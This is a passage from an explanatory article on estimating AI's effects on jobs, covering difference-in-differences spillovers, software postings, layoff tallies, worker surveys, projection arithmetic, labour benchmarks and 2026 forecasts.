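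In the Budget Lab comparison, employment in exposed occupations grew about 1 percent more than in less exposed ones between early 2022 and early 2026, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT and later models. The data are compatible with anything from 5 percent less to 8 percent more. The design had an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss of 9 percent. If all the time that workers say AI saved them had become lost work, the loss would have been about 5 percent, assuming that AI hours rise in proportion to exposure. The data cannot exclude a loss of that size.

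## Effects that reach beyond the comparison

A difference-in-differences estimate gives only a relative effect, so it may not show how many jobs a release eliminated, even if it is precise and no rival cause explains it. If the release also changed the comparison work, the same gap between the two groups can accompany an overall loss of jobs, no change or a gain.

### The same gap with different totals

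If an economy has 100 exposed jobs and 100 others, and a release opens a 10-point gap between the two groups, any of these effects could have produced that gap.

| What happened | Effect on exposed jobs | Effect on other jobs | Gap | Effect on all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers left employment | −10 | 0 | −10 | −5% |
| Displaced workers moved to other jobs | −5 | +5 | −10 | 0% |
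| Cheaper services raised demand | +2 | +12 | −10 | +7% |

Raw job counts can't be used to tell which row is right, because they include changes that would have happened without the release. Suppose ten displaced workers left employment, but each group would have gained five jobs without the release. Exposed jobs then fall by five and other jobs rise by five, as if five writers had become receptionists and nobody had left employment.

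Let $g$ be the gap, $s$ the effect of the release on the other jobs, and $w$ the exposed share of all jobs. Then

$$\text{effect on exposed work} = g + s, \qquad \text{total effect} = w\,g + s$$

In the table, $w$ is one half, $g$ is −10, and $s$ is 0, 5 or 12. Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) explains why the regression can't estimate $s$, which economists call the missing intercept. The regression estimates how outcomes differ between more and less exposed work, and its constant for each month absorbs any shift that affects both.

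In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data, the estimated number of missing jobs depends on whether displaced workers moved into the less exposed jobs used for comparison. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 held exposed jobs and 43 held less exposed ones. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47. If the release didn't affect the less exposed jobs, the exposed ones would otherwise have grown to about 63, so 12 are missing. If every displaced young worker took a less exposed job instead, about five people moved and no jobs are missing, but both groups would have shrunk by 2 percent even without the release. Both readings give the same 19 percent shortfall in exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones. The second is possible because a general slowdown in hiring shrinks the youngest age group first.

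A researcher who wants the total effect needs outside evidence on $s$. Wolf's *The Missing Intercept* gives conditions under which an economy adjusts to extra private spending exactly as it does to extra government spending. Under those conditions, researchers can use evidence on government spending to estimate the missing intercept, and for the 2008 US tax rebates this evidence suggests a value close to zero. No comparable evidence exists for a new AI model, which changes how much labour a task takes rather than how much anyone spends.

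In practice, forecasters publish a partial total. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) estimates that AI lowered American payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year, net of a gain of 9,000 a month where AI assists workers. The bank expects the true loss to be smaller, because the estimate doesn't fully include data-centre construction or the extra hiring that higher productivity and incomes bring.

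### Which way each spillover biases the estimate

The estimate exaggerates the loss in exposed work if the release adds work to the control group, and understates it if the release removes work there.

Displaced workers who move into the control group distort the estimate most when that group is small. Suppose 10 of 100 writers lose their jobs and all become editors, so writing employment falls 10 percent. With 100 editors as the control group, the estimated effect on employment is −20 percent. With 10,000 workers of all kinds, it is −10.1 percent. But the occupations most likely to satisfy parallel trends are those that resemble the treated one, and displaced people look for work there first. For wages, the bias reverses. If the newcomers push down editors' pay, the comparison understates the fall in writers' pay.

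Cheaper services can also create work elsewhere. A shop that pays less for product descriptions may list more products and hire more packers, and if packers are in the control group, the writers' loss will look too large. Extra orders for descriptions don't cause this bias because they are part of the effect on writers. But if a company moves its budget from video to cheap AI-assisted text, video editors lose work, and a study that uses them as controls will understate what writers lost.

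Tasks can move between occupations without anyone changing jobs. When a marketing manager starts writing her own copy with ChatGPT, the study correctly finds fewer copywriters but overstates the fall in paid writing, because she now does that work under another job title. The 500,000 missing coder jobs include any whose tasks moved to other occupations in this way. Occasionally a task moves into the exposed occupation instead. If a developer uses an AI tool to design her own screens, a designer in the control group may lose his job, which hides part of the displacement.

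New kinds of work bias the estimate in a direction that depends on how statisticians classify them. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up* says that standard data can struggle to capture such jobs. An "AI engineer" counted as a software developer makes the exposed group look healthier. An electrician who wires a data centre is counted in construction, a natural control because it is one of the least exposed industries, and so makes the exposed group look worse by comparison.

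Goldman's economists estimate that construction jobs exposed to data centres have risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the broader trend in construction (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). American construction employs roughly 8 million people, so data centre construction may have added about 4 percent to the industry's employment. A study that compared office workers with builders alone would wrongly count those 4 points as displacement. The bias would be far smaller if the study used all workers less exposed to AI as controls. The 319,000 figure depends on the trend used for comparison, and much of the work ends when the buildings are finished.

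Effects that reach everyone equally don't change the gap between the groups being compared. In a survey reported in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), the average American worker saw a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, whether or not they used it at work. If that fear made every household spend 1 percent less, employers of all kinds would need fewer people, and difference-in-differences would miss the whole loss. It would also miss a general rise in hiring if cheaper services left households with more to spend.

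### Software job postings after Claude Code

Studying only the exposed work removes the need for a control group, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the release. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported in 2026 that American postings for software developers had risen by almost 15 percent since Anthropic launched Claude Code in late February 2025. All postings fell by 7 percent over the same period. Software postings rose by about 24 percent relative to all postings, the opposite of what displacement would suggest.

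Indeed also gives both series relative to February 2020, which makes it possible to work out roughly where each stood at the launch.

| Postings (February 2020 = 100) | February 2020 | February 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | about 63 | 72.5 |
| All jobs | 100 | about 107 | about 100 |

Relative to all jobs, software postings have fallen about 27 percent since 2020 but risen 24 percent since Claude Code launched in February 2025. Most of the fall came in 2022 and 2023, when software postings dropped by more than half, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*. Postings were largely stable from 2024. A researcher who started the series in November 2022 would blame ChatGPT for a slump that began before its release, and one who started it in February 2025 may credit Claude Code with a recovery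 from a slump that had already ended.

The same reversal appears across occupations. Postings fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI between May 2022, the peak of the labour market, and May 2026, but those occupations generally rebounded most between May 2025 and May 2026. Indeed is inclined to think this may be because newer tools create demand for the people who use them. The rebound could also have happened because office hiring had fallen too far. Interest rates had come down from their peak by then, and in July 2025 Congress reversed the 2022 tax change for domestic research spending. Software's share of postings rose in most of the large economies that Indeed examined, but not in Germany or France, although Claude Code was available there too.

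Senior roles made up 71 percent of the rebound in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37 percent, with some postings in both categories. The 71 percent doesn't by itself show a shift away from juniors, because senior roles may already have made up that share of postings. But the figures are also consistent with junior openings continuing to fall while the total rises.

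The 15 percent rise in postings counts against the claim that coding agents had caused demand for developers to collapse by mid-2026. It doesn't rule out displacement, since postings might have risen more without Claude Code.

### Jobs missing from a trend

The invented firms that replaced fewer of the junior copywriters who left had 87 of them after three years instead of 100, although they dismissed nobody. A tally of AI layoffs would show zero, and so would a survey that asked the 87 whether they had lost a job to AI. Finding the 13 missing jobs requires an estimate of how many junior copywriters the firms would otherwise have employed, and the simplest way to make one is to project past employment forward.

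A November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, estimates how many white-collar jobs there would be if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. According to Irwin and Brown, the estimate is about 33.4 million, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. That shortfall includes jobs that employers never advertised, which a count of layoffs would miss. The method also needs no control group, so workers who move into other occupations can't distort the estimate by inflating employment in that group.

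However, the gap also includes the effects of everything else that has happened since 2019. The report's researchers mention higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring. The shortfall also depends on the slope of the trend line. It is 4.5 percent after about seven years, so growth only 0.65 percentage points a year below the old trend would account for all of it, and an ageing population could explain part of such a slowdown. A line that began in 2010, after the recession, would probably be steeper and give a bigger shortfall.

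White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other jobs grew by 4.4 million. The other 800,000 or so of the 1.5 million missing jobs are ones that would have been added if employment had followed the line. AI may have displaced fewer than 700,000 jobs, since employers would have reversed some of their pandemic hiring anyway. The 1.5 million could also be too low, if demand for AI-related office work offsets larger losses in other office jobs. The most specific clue in the report is that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. That drop is small. If the average share had been 20 percent, it would have fallen to between 18.4 and 19.4 percent.

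### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg notes that the count includes only cuts that companies announced and attributed to AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes, unposted openings and quiet attrition.

The reasons employers give for job cuts also change far faster than technology does. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps a similar tally, and its *Challenger Report* (2026) for May shows that AI's share of announced cuts rose from 7 percent in January 2026 to 40 percent in May. Employers attributed a record 38,579 cuts to AI in May and 1,265 in October. In November the number was 20,992, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's figures. Displacement can't plausibly have fallen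 by 97 percent in five months and then risen sixteenfold in one. The swings probably came from a few large announcements and from changes in how willing companies were to mention AI.

Some announced job cuts are years away. In a November example cited in *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. CME Group (2025) cautions that the job-cut report doesn't separate near-term cuts from distant ones, or layoffs from positions that companies leave empty when people go. Such a tally therefore includes attrition only when a company announces it.

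Employers' attribution of job cuts to AI can be wrong in either direction. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the tally records what employers say, not an independent finding about each cut. A company may blame AI rather than weak sales because that sounds better to investors, or avoid mentioning AI because it sounds worse to staff. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, adds that companies may be spending the money for jobs on AI even where AI isn't doing the work. If a company dismisses a recruiter to pay for computing power, the recruiter's job is displaced by any reasonable definition. But the loss doesn't depend on how exposed recruiting is to AI, so a comparison of more and less exposed occupations could miss it.

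Corporate statements are more useful when a researcher connects them to hiring. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis in which Goldman's Ronnie Walker found that companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply that year. Across the economy, Walker found no relationship between AI exposure and labour market outcomes. Tracking job openings captures jobs that companies chose not to advertise, but a company under pressure to save money has reason both to talk about AI and to hire less.

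### Asking workers whether AI took their job

Worker surveys give a much larger estimate of job losses. Dixon's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* reports a YouGov poll of 1,250 employed Americans in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job due to AI since 2023, 6 percent had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. Three percent of the 163.2 million people in work is about 4.9 million, more than twenty times Goldman's count of layoffs. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) calculates that sampling error alone gives a range of 3.4 to 6.5 million.

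Rare events are hard to measure this way. If 2 in every 100 people who had not lost a job to AI answered yes, by mistake or because they guessed wrongly about why they were dismissed, they would account for almost 2 of the 3 percentage points. Between 3 and 4 percent said they weren't sure. Workers also know only what employers tell them, and their answers depend heavily on the question. SmarterArticles cites a Gallup survey in which 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the primary reason, and a commercial poll in which 53 percent of laid-off workers believed it had contributed.

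The more serious problem is that Dixon's poll included only people with jobs. Nearly everyone who answered yes had therefore already found other work or kept a second job. The 3 percent leaves out displaced workers who were still unemployed or had given up looking, so comparing it with the 6 percent who had new kinds of jobs doesn't show that AI created more work than it destroyed.

Sampling people who have lost a job fixes this but leaves few respondents. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* describes a 2025 survey of 139 Americans who had lost a job in the past year. Nine percent said AI had reduced the need for their role and 4 percent said it had replaced them, with a margin of error of about ten points. Even a much larger survey of this kind would miss graduates who were never hired.

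## Using displacement estimates to forecast automation

A displacement estimate describes the effect of particular models over a particular period. Raymond and Dillon found that Copilot reduced technical hiring by 36 percent in 2023 and 2024 at firms that bought it because of a contract review. That result alone is weak evidence about what a coding agent will do in 2028. To forecast from it, one has to make assumptions about how much use will grow, how much more work each hour of use will replace, and how buyers will respond to cheaper output.

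### A projection step by step

The first input is an effect per unit, such as the percentage fall in employment for each extra point of work time that people spend with AI. The forecaster multiplies it by the expected rise in AI hours, then adjusts for better models and for extra demand:

$$\text{loss} = e \times \Delta H \times c \times (1 - d)$$

Here $e$ is the measured effect per point of AI hours, and $\Delta H$ is the expected rise in those hours. The factor $c$ is how much work a future AI hour removes relative to an AI hour during the study, and $d$ is the share of the loss that demand arriving after the study ends restores. The measured fall in employment already reflects demand that arrived during the study, so including that demand in $d$ would count it twice.

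Suppose a study of an invented occupation finds that employment falls by 0.3 percent for each percentage point increase in the share of work time spent using AI, with a standard error of 0.1. A forecaster expects that share to rise from 10 to 25 percent in three years, each hour of AI use to displace 1.5 times as much work as it did in the study, and later demand to restore a quarter of the lost employment. The projected fall in employment is 0.3 × 15 × 1.5 × 0.75, or about 5 percent. The table shows how this projection changes when one input is varied at a time.

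| Input | Central value | Range | Projected change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect per point of AI hours ($e$) | 0.3% | 0.1 to 0.5% | −1.7 to −8.4% |
| Rise in AI hours ($\Delta H$) | 15 points | 5 to 30 points | −1.7 to −10.1% |
| Work removed per AI hour, relative to the study ($c$) | 1.5 | 1 to 3 | −3.4 to −10.1% |
| Share of loss that later demand restores ($d$) | 0.25 | 0 to 1.25 | −6.8 to +1.7% |

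Employment rises by about 0.1 percent if every input takes its most favourable value and falls by 45 percent if every input takes its least favourable. A paper's reported standard error covers only the first row. Of the inputs here, only demand can turn the loss into a gain.

Real estimates of $e$ are less certain than the invented one. Dividing the interval for the Budget Lab comparison by Meng and Chen's 12.9-point difference in AI hours gives a range from a loss of about 0.4 percent per point to a gain of about 0.6 percent. A forecast that uses an $e$ from a difference-in-differences study also covers only the gap between exposed and less exposed work, which may differ from the total effect.

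The range for AI hours is wide because measures of use are growing at different speeds. Americans' AI hours rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent of work time between late 2024 and mid-2026, and at that pace they would add about 4 points in three years. But Newsroom America reports an OpenAI analysis in which weekly requests to the company's most advanced models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026. Some of that growth may be people switching from older models, and an agent can send many requests while its user does something else. User counts are no better a guide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts generative AI use at nearly 53 percent of the population, so the number of users can't double again, even though the amount of work each user gives to AI can.

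Timing causes a separate error. In the example of the 100 junior copywriters, hiring fell once, by a fifth, and headcount was 6 percent lower after a year but eventually settles 20 percent lower. Treating the 6 percent as the whole effect therefore gives a forecast that is far too low. Adding another 6 points every year gives 18 percent by the third year, when the true figure is 13, and more than the eventual 20 percent in the fourth.

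### Why the effect per unit changes

Suppose a report takes an hour to write without AI. With a model that assists throughout, the writer finishes in 40 minutes, so 40 minutes of AI use save 20. A later model writes the whole report and the writer spends 5 minutes instructing and checking it, so 5 minutes of AI use save 55. The time saved per hour of AI use has risen 22-fold, while hours of AI use have fallen by seven-eighths. A forecaster who assumed the old saving per hour would wrongly predict that displacement was falling.

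Borri and colleagues found signs of such a change in job advertisements. Over their whole sample, a company one standard deviation more exposed to AI agents had about 2 percent lower growth in advertisements over the next six months. After Claude Code 2.0 came out, the gap was between 4 and 5 percent. Exposure to AI use in general had no significant relation to advertisements once they controlled for exposure to agents. The standard errors were about 2 points, so the doubling could be due to chance. Still, the contrast between agents and other AI use is a reason not to apply an effect measured on chatbots to agents. The effect can also change sign if a market passes the turning point in Qiao and colleagues' inflection-point model.

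Exposure scores also go out of date. If an occupation's score stays at its 2023 value while models learn to do twice as many of its tasks, the estimated effect per unit of exposure will double, even if each task that AI takes over eliminates as many jobs as before. Old scores can also be too high. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic note that Eloundou and colleagues' ratings treat authorising drug refills as fully exposed, although the task does not appear in Claude's logs. They suggest that legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks can hold back such uses. If one of these obstacles is removed, employment may change without a new model release.

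### A century of telephone operators

Reorganising the firm is often the slowest part of automation. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines AT&T, the largest American company for most of the twentieth century. Telephone operators, who connected calls by hand, once made up over half its workforce. Inventors had developed mechanical call switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began replacing operators only in the late 1910s and did not finish until late in the century.

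Telephone operators had a narrow job, but nearly every other activity in the company depended on how they worked, so AT&T first had to adapt both the machines and the firm. Even then, mechanical switching was profitable only in larger markets, so it spread as the technology improved and service areas grew. A displacement study in 1910, a quarter of a century after the invention, would have found no displacement, and a forecaster who extrapolated from that result would not have predicted that AT&T would mechanise over half of the American network between 1920 and 1940.

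About one in 13 working women was once a switchboard operator, according to Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators* (2024). In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared cities where AT&T mechanised switching at different times. Most operator jobs disappeared, but later generations of young women were as likely to be employed as before because clerical and service work grew, including new kinds of work. Women who were already operators were more likely ten years later to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. A forecast that correctly predicted the loss of operator jobs would therefore have been badly wrong if used to predict young women's employment.

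AI should spread faster than telephone exchanges did, because a firm can open an account in minutes and needs no new buildings. But AT&T's delay came partly from the work surrounding the task, which firms adopting AI also have to change. For example, a customer service department that answers queries with AI has to change how it handles refunds, complaints and records before it can run with fewer people.

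### Tests of AI on paid work

Another kind of forecast is based on what models can already do, not on past displacement. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, covers tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts compare a model's result with a professional's, and the score is the share of tasks on which they judge the model's result to be at least as good.

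The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built a harder test, the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from real freelance commissions. It contains 240 projects in 23 kinds of digital work, such as product design, architecture and video. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as what the paid freelancer delivered.

| Date | Best GDPval score | Best automation rate, Remote Labor Index |
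|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | 47% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| July 2026 | | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| November 2026 | | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The first GDPval score comes from CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality*, and the second comes from *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* traces the automation rate up to Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that model's score and a score of 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement of Astra included no GDPval score.

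Extrapolating these scores in a straight line works badly. At the pace of its first five months, GDPval would have reached 100 percent in July 2026, but the 44 occupations it covers did not collapse. The Remote Labor Index gained 1.7 points in its first four months. At that pace it would have reached about 8 percent by November, but the best model reached 41 percent. Part of the rise came from better test conditions. Early models had one hour per project, while later ones had up to 24 hours, more software and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts.

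*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), found that progress on text-based tasks is usually broad and gradual, with little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. The finding is based on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, which mostly covers visual work, Anthropic's leading public model went from 17.9 to 41.3 percent in a single upgrade. A forecaster may therefore need different growth rates for writing and for design.

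### High scores and small effects

A model can do well on these tests yet displace few people because jobs involve more than the tests measure. GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours and come with clear instructions, and the model delivers one finished result without asking questions. Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores would lead people to spend more time delegating and checking work, but would not automate whole occupations. If a project has five linked steps and a model has an independent 74 percent chance of doing each one acceptably, it has a 22 percent chance of getting through all five.

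Epoch AI tried to reproduce more of what a job involves by testing models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models scored 65 percent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

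Whether a higher score displaces freelancers also depends on cost. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index billed an average of about $600 per project. Suppose a client lets an AI attempt every project for $150, the spending limit that the testers set for Fable 5, and hires a freelancer whenever the attempt fails. At an automation rate of 15.8 percent, the average project costs 150 + 0.842 × 600 = $655, which is more than hiring the freelancer at once. At 41.3 percent it costs $502. On these figures, the client saves money only when the automation rate is above 25 percent, so a rise from 3 to 16 percent might displace almost nobody, while a rise from 16 to 41 percent might displace many, even if technical progress is steady.

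Checking the work raises that threshold. If checking took about $100 of the client's time per project, it would cancel the whole saving at 41 percent. Some failures are also hard to spot. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. For two newer models, the automation rates from an automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety were two to three times those from human judges.

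Workers can also be displaced while benchmark scores are low. Freelance writers lost work in 2023, long before any model passed 3 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The index didn't reflect that loss because it leaves out most writing. Displacement estimates are limited to the period their data cover. The payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used end in June 2026, so they can't show the effects of a model released that November.

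Both approaches can be tested on Upwork, where the index gets its projects and where records show contracts and payments. If models do, say, product animation well and at low cost for two years, while animation contracts keep pace with contracts for work that AI cannot do, capability scores are a poor guide to displacement. If contracts and pay instead fall several times faster than earlier estimates implied, extrapolating from past effects was the mistake. A forecaster could also check whether the kinds of work with the biggest gains in scores lose contracts first. Project length does not help identify those kinds of work, because the models' success rate on the index does not fall as the human hours rise.

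### The record of earlier forecasts

Massenkoff and McCrory review a prominent measure of which American jobs firms could move abroad. It marked roughly a quarter as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs had kept up healthy growth. Offshoring may still have displaced workers, because the jobs might have grown faster without it. Even so, their growth shows that a vulnerability score can't serve as a forecast of decline. The score identified work that could move, but didn't estimate how much of it would or how fast demand for the rest would rise.

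US Bureau of Labor Statistics projections got the direction of occupational growth right, but added little to what a straight line through past growth would have predicted. Any new forecast should at least be more accurate than the occupation's own past trend. If a projection based on AI exposure isn't, the exposure data hasn't improved the forecast.

The Bureau's current projections for 2024 to 2034 already include a weak relationship between AI exposure and employment growth: for every 10 points of observed exposure, projected growth over the decade is 0.6 points lower. Computer programmers have an observed exposure of 75 percent, so the fitted line implies about 4.5 points less growth than in an unexposed occupation, or less than half a point a year. Crane and Soto estimate that annual employment growth for coders has been about 3 points lower since ChatGPT. If that slowdown continued,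 the gap would exceed the 4.5 points projected for the whole decade in the second year.

Forecasts based on AI's capabilities can also fail. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) describes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's advice, ten years earlier, that hospitals stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI is now common in medical imaging, and American regulators have cleared more than 500 products. Yet radiologists are in short supply, partly because an ageing population needs more scans. Besides reading scans, radiologists weigh them against patients' histories, judge urgency and sign reports.

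### Forecasts in 2026

Current forecasts range from almost no net effect to mass unemployment. At the low end, AIAIAI.FYI's *Jobs & economy* reports that the World Economic Forum expects 89 million net new jobs worldwide by 2032, with AI adding 400,000 of them. The 400,000 is a net figure, so it would be the same if AI created ten million jobs and removed 9.6 million.

Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, summarises an international survey in which 78 percent of firms use AI but executives report a net employment effect close to zero over the past three years. More than 40 percent of firms expect AI to change their employment, with some expecting increases and others decreases. Executives expect AI to add 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next three years, up from 0.2. If all of that added productivity led to job losses, employment would be about 1.8 percent lower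 after three years.

In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026), the economist Guy Berger forecasts further falls in unemployment and low employment growth into at least early 2027. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Elon Musk has suggested that, if AI goes well, probably nobody will have a job.

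Some of these forecasts differ only because they cover different places, dates and groups of workers. The real disagreement between Amodei and the others is about what happens to displaced people. American unemployment is about 4 percent, and about 45 percent of unemployed people leave unemployment each month. For those figures to hold steady, about 1.9 percent of employed people must become unemployed each month. Unemployment of 10 percent would require that share to rise to 5 percent, or some eight million people a month. Unemployment could also reach 10 percent with no rise in job losses if the share leaving unemployment fell from 45 to 17 percent a month. Amodei's forecast could therefore come true without a wave of layoffs if new work became much harder to find.

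Optimistic forecasts assume that AI won't also be able to do the jobs that displaced people would move into. Telephone operating is one precedent, since clerical and service jobs absorbed the next generation of young women when it was automated. It would be a poor precedent if AI could do the new jobs too. That depends on how far AI capability advances, and a study of past releases has no data on this. Executives can report their own staffing plans, but not those of firms that don't exist yet, which may hire more people or need far fewer.

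### What to watch, and in what order

Freelance platforms are the first place to look, because demand there reacts fastest. The most useful data to track are contracts and payments in the kinds of work where models have just improved, compared with similar work where they haven't. A relative fall is an early warning about that type of task, but its size isn't a reliable estimate of the effect on ordinary employment.

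Junior hiring comes next, and the payroll and government records already show a shortfall. Since young people in exposed industries also lost ground in the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, comparing them with older workers in the same industries isn't enough to attribute the shortfall to AI. A forecaster should also check whether hiring falls fastest in work where AI use is growing, and whether it stays low when the rest of the labour market improves.

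Vacancies may move slightly earlier than hires and are reported more often, but they are weaker evidence because employers can reword an advertisement without changing the job. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, tracks Indeed's job postings alongside weekly ADP employment growth and unemployment insurance claims. If vacancies fall in construction and nursing as much as in software, the cause is probably a general slowdown.

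An effect of AI will be visible in freelance contracts and junior hiring long before it stands out in total national employment. American payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, while unemployment fell to 4.03 percent and revisions took 78,000 jobs off earlier estimates. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI slows payroll growth by 16,000 jobs a month, about a fifth of that revision.
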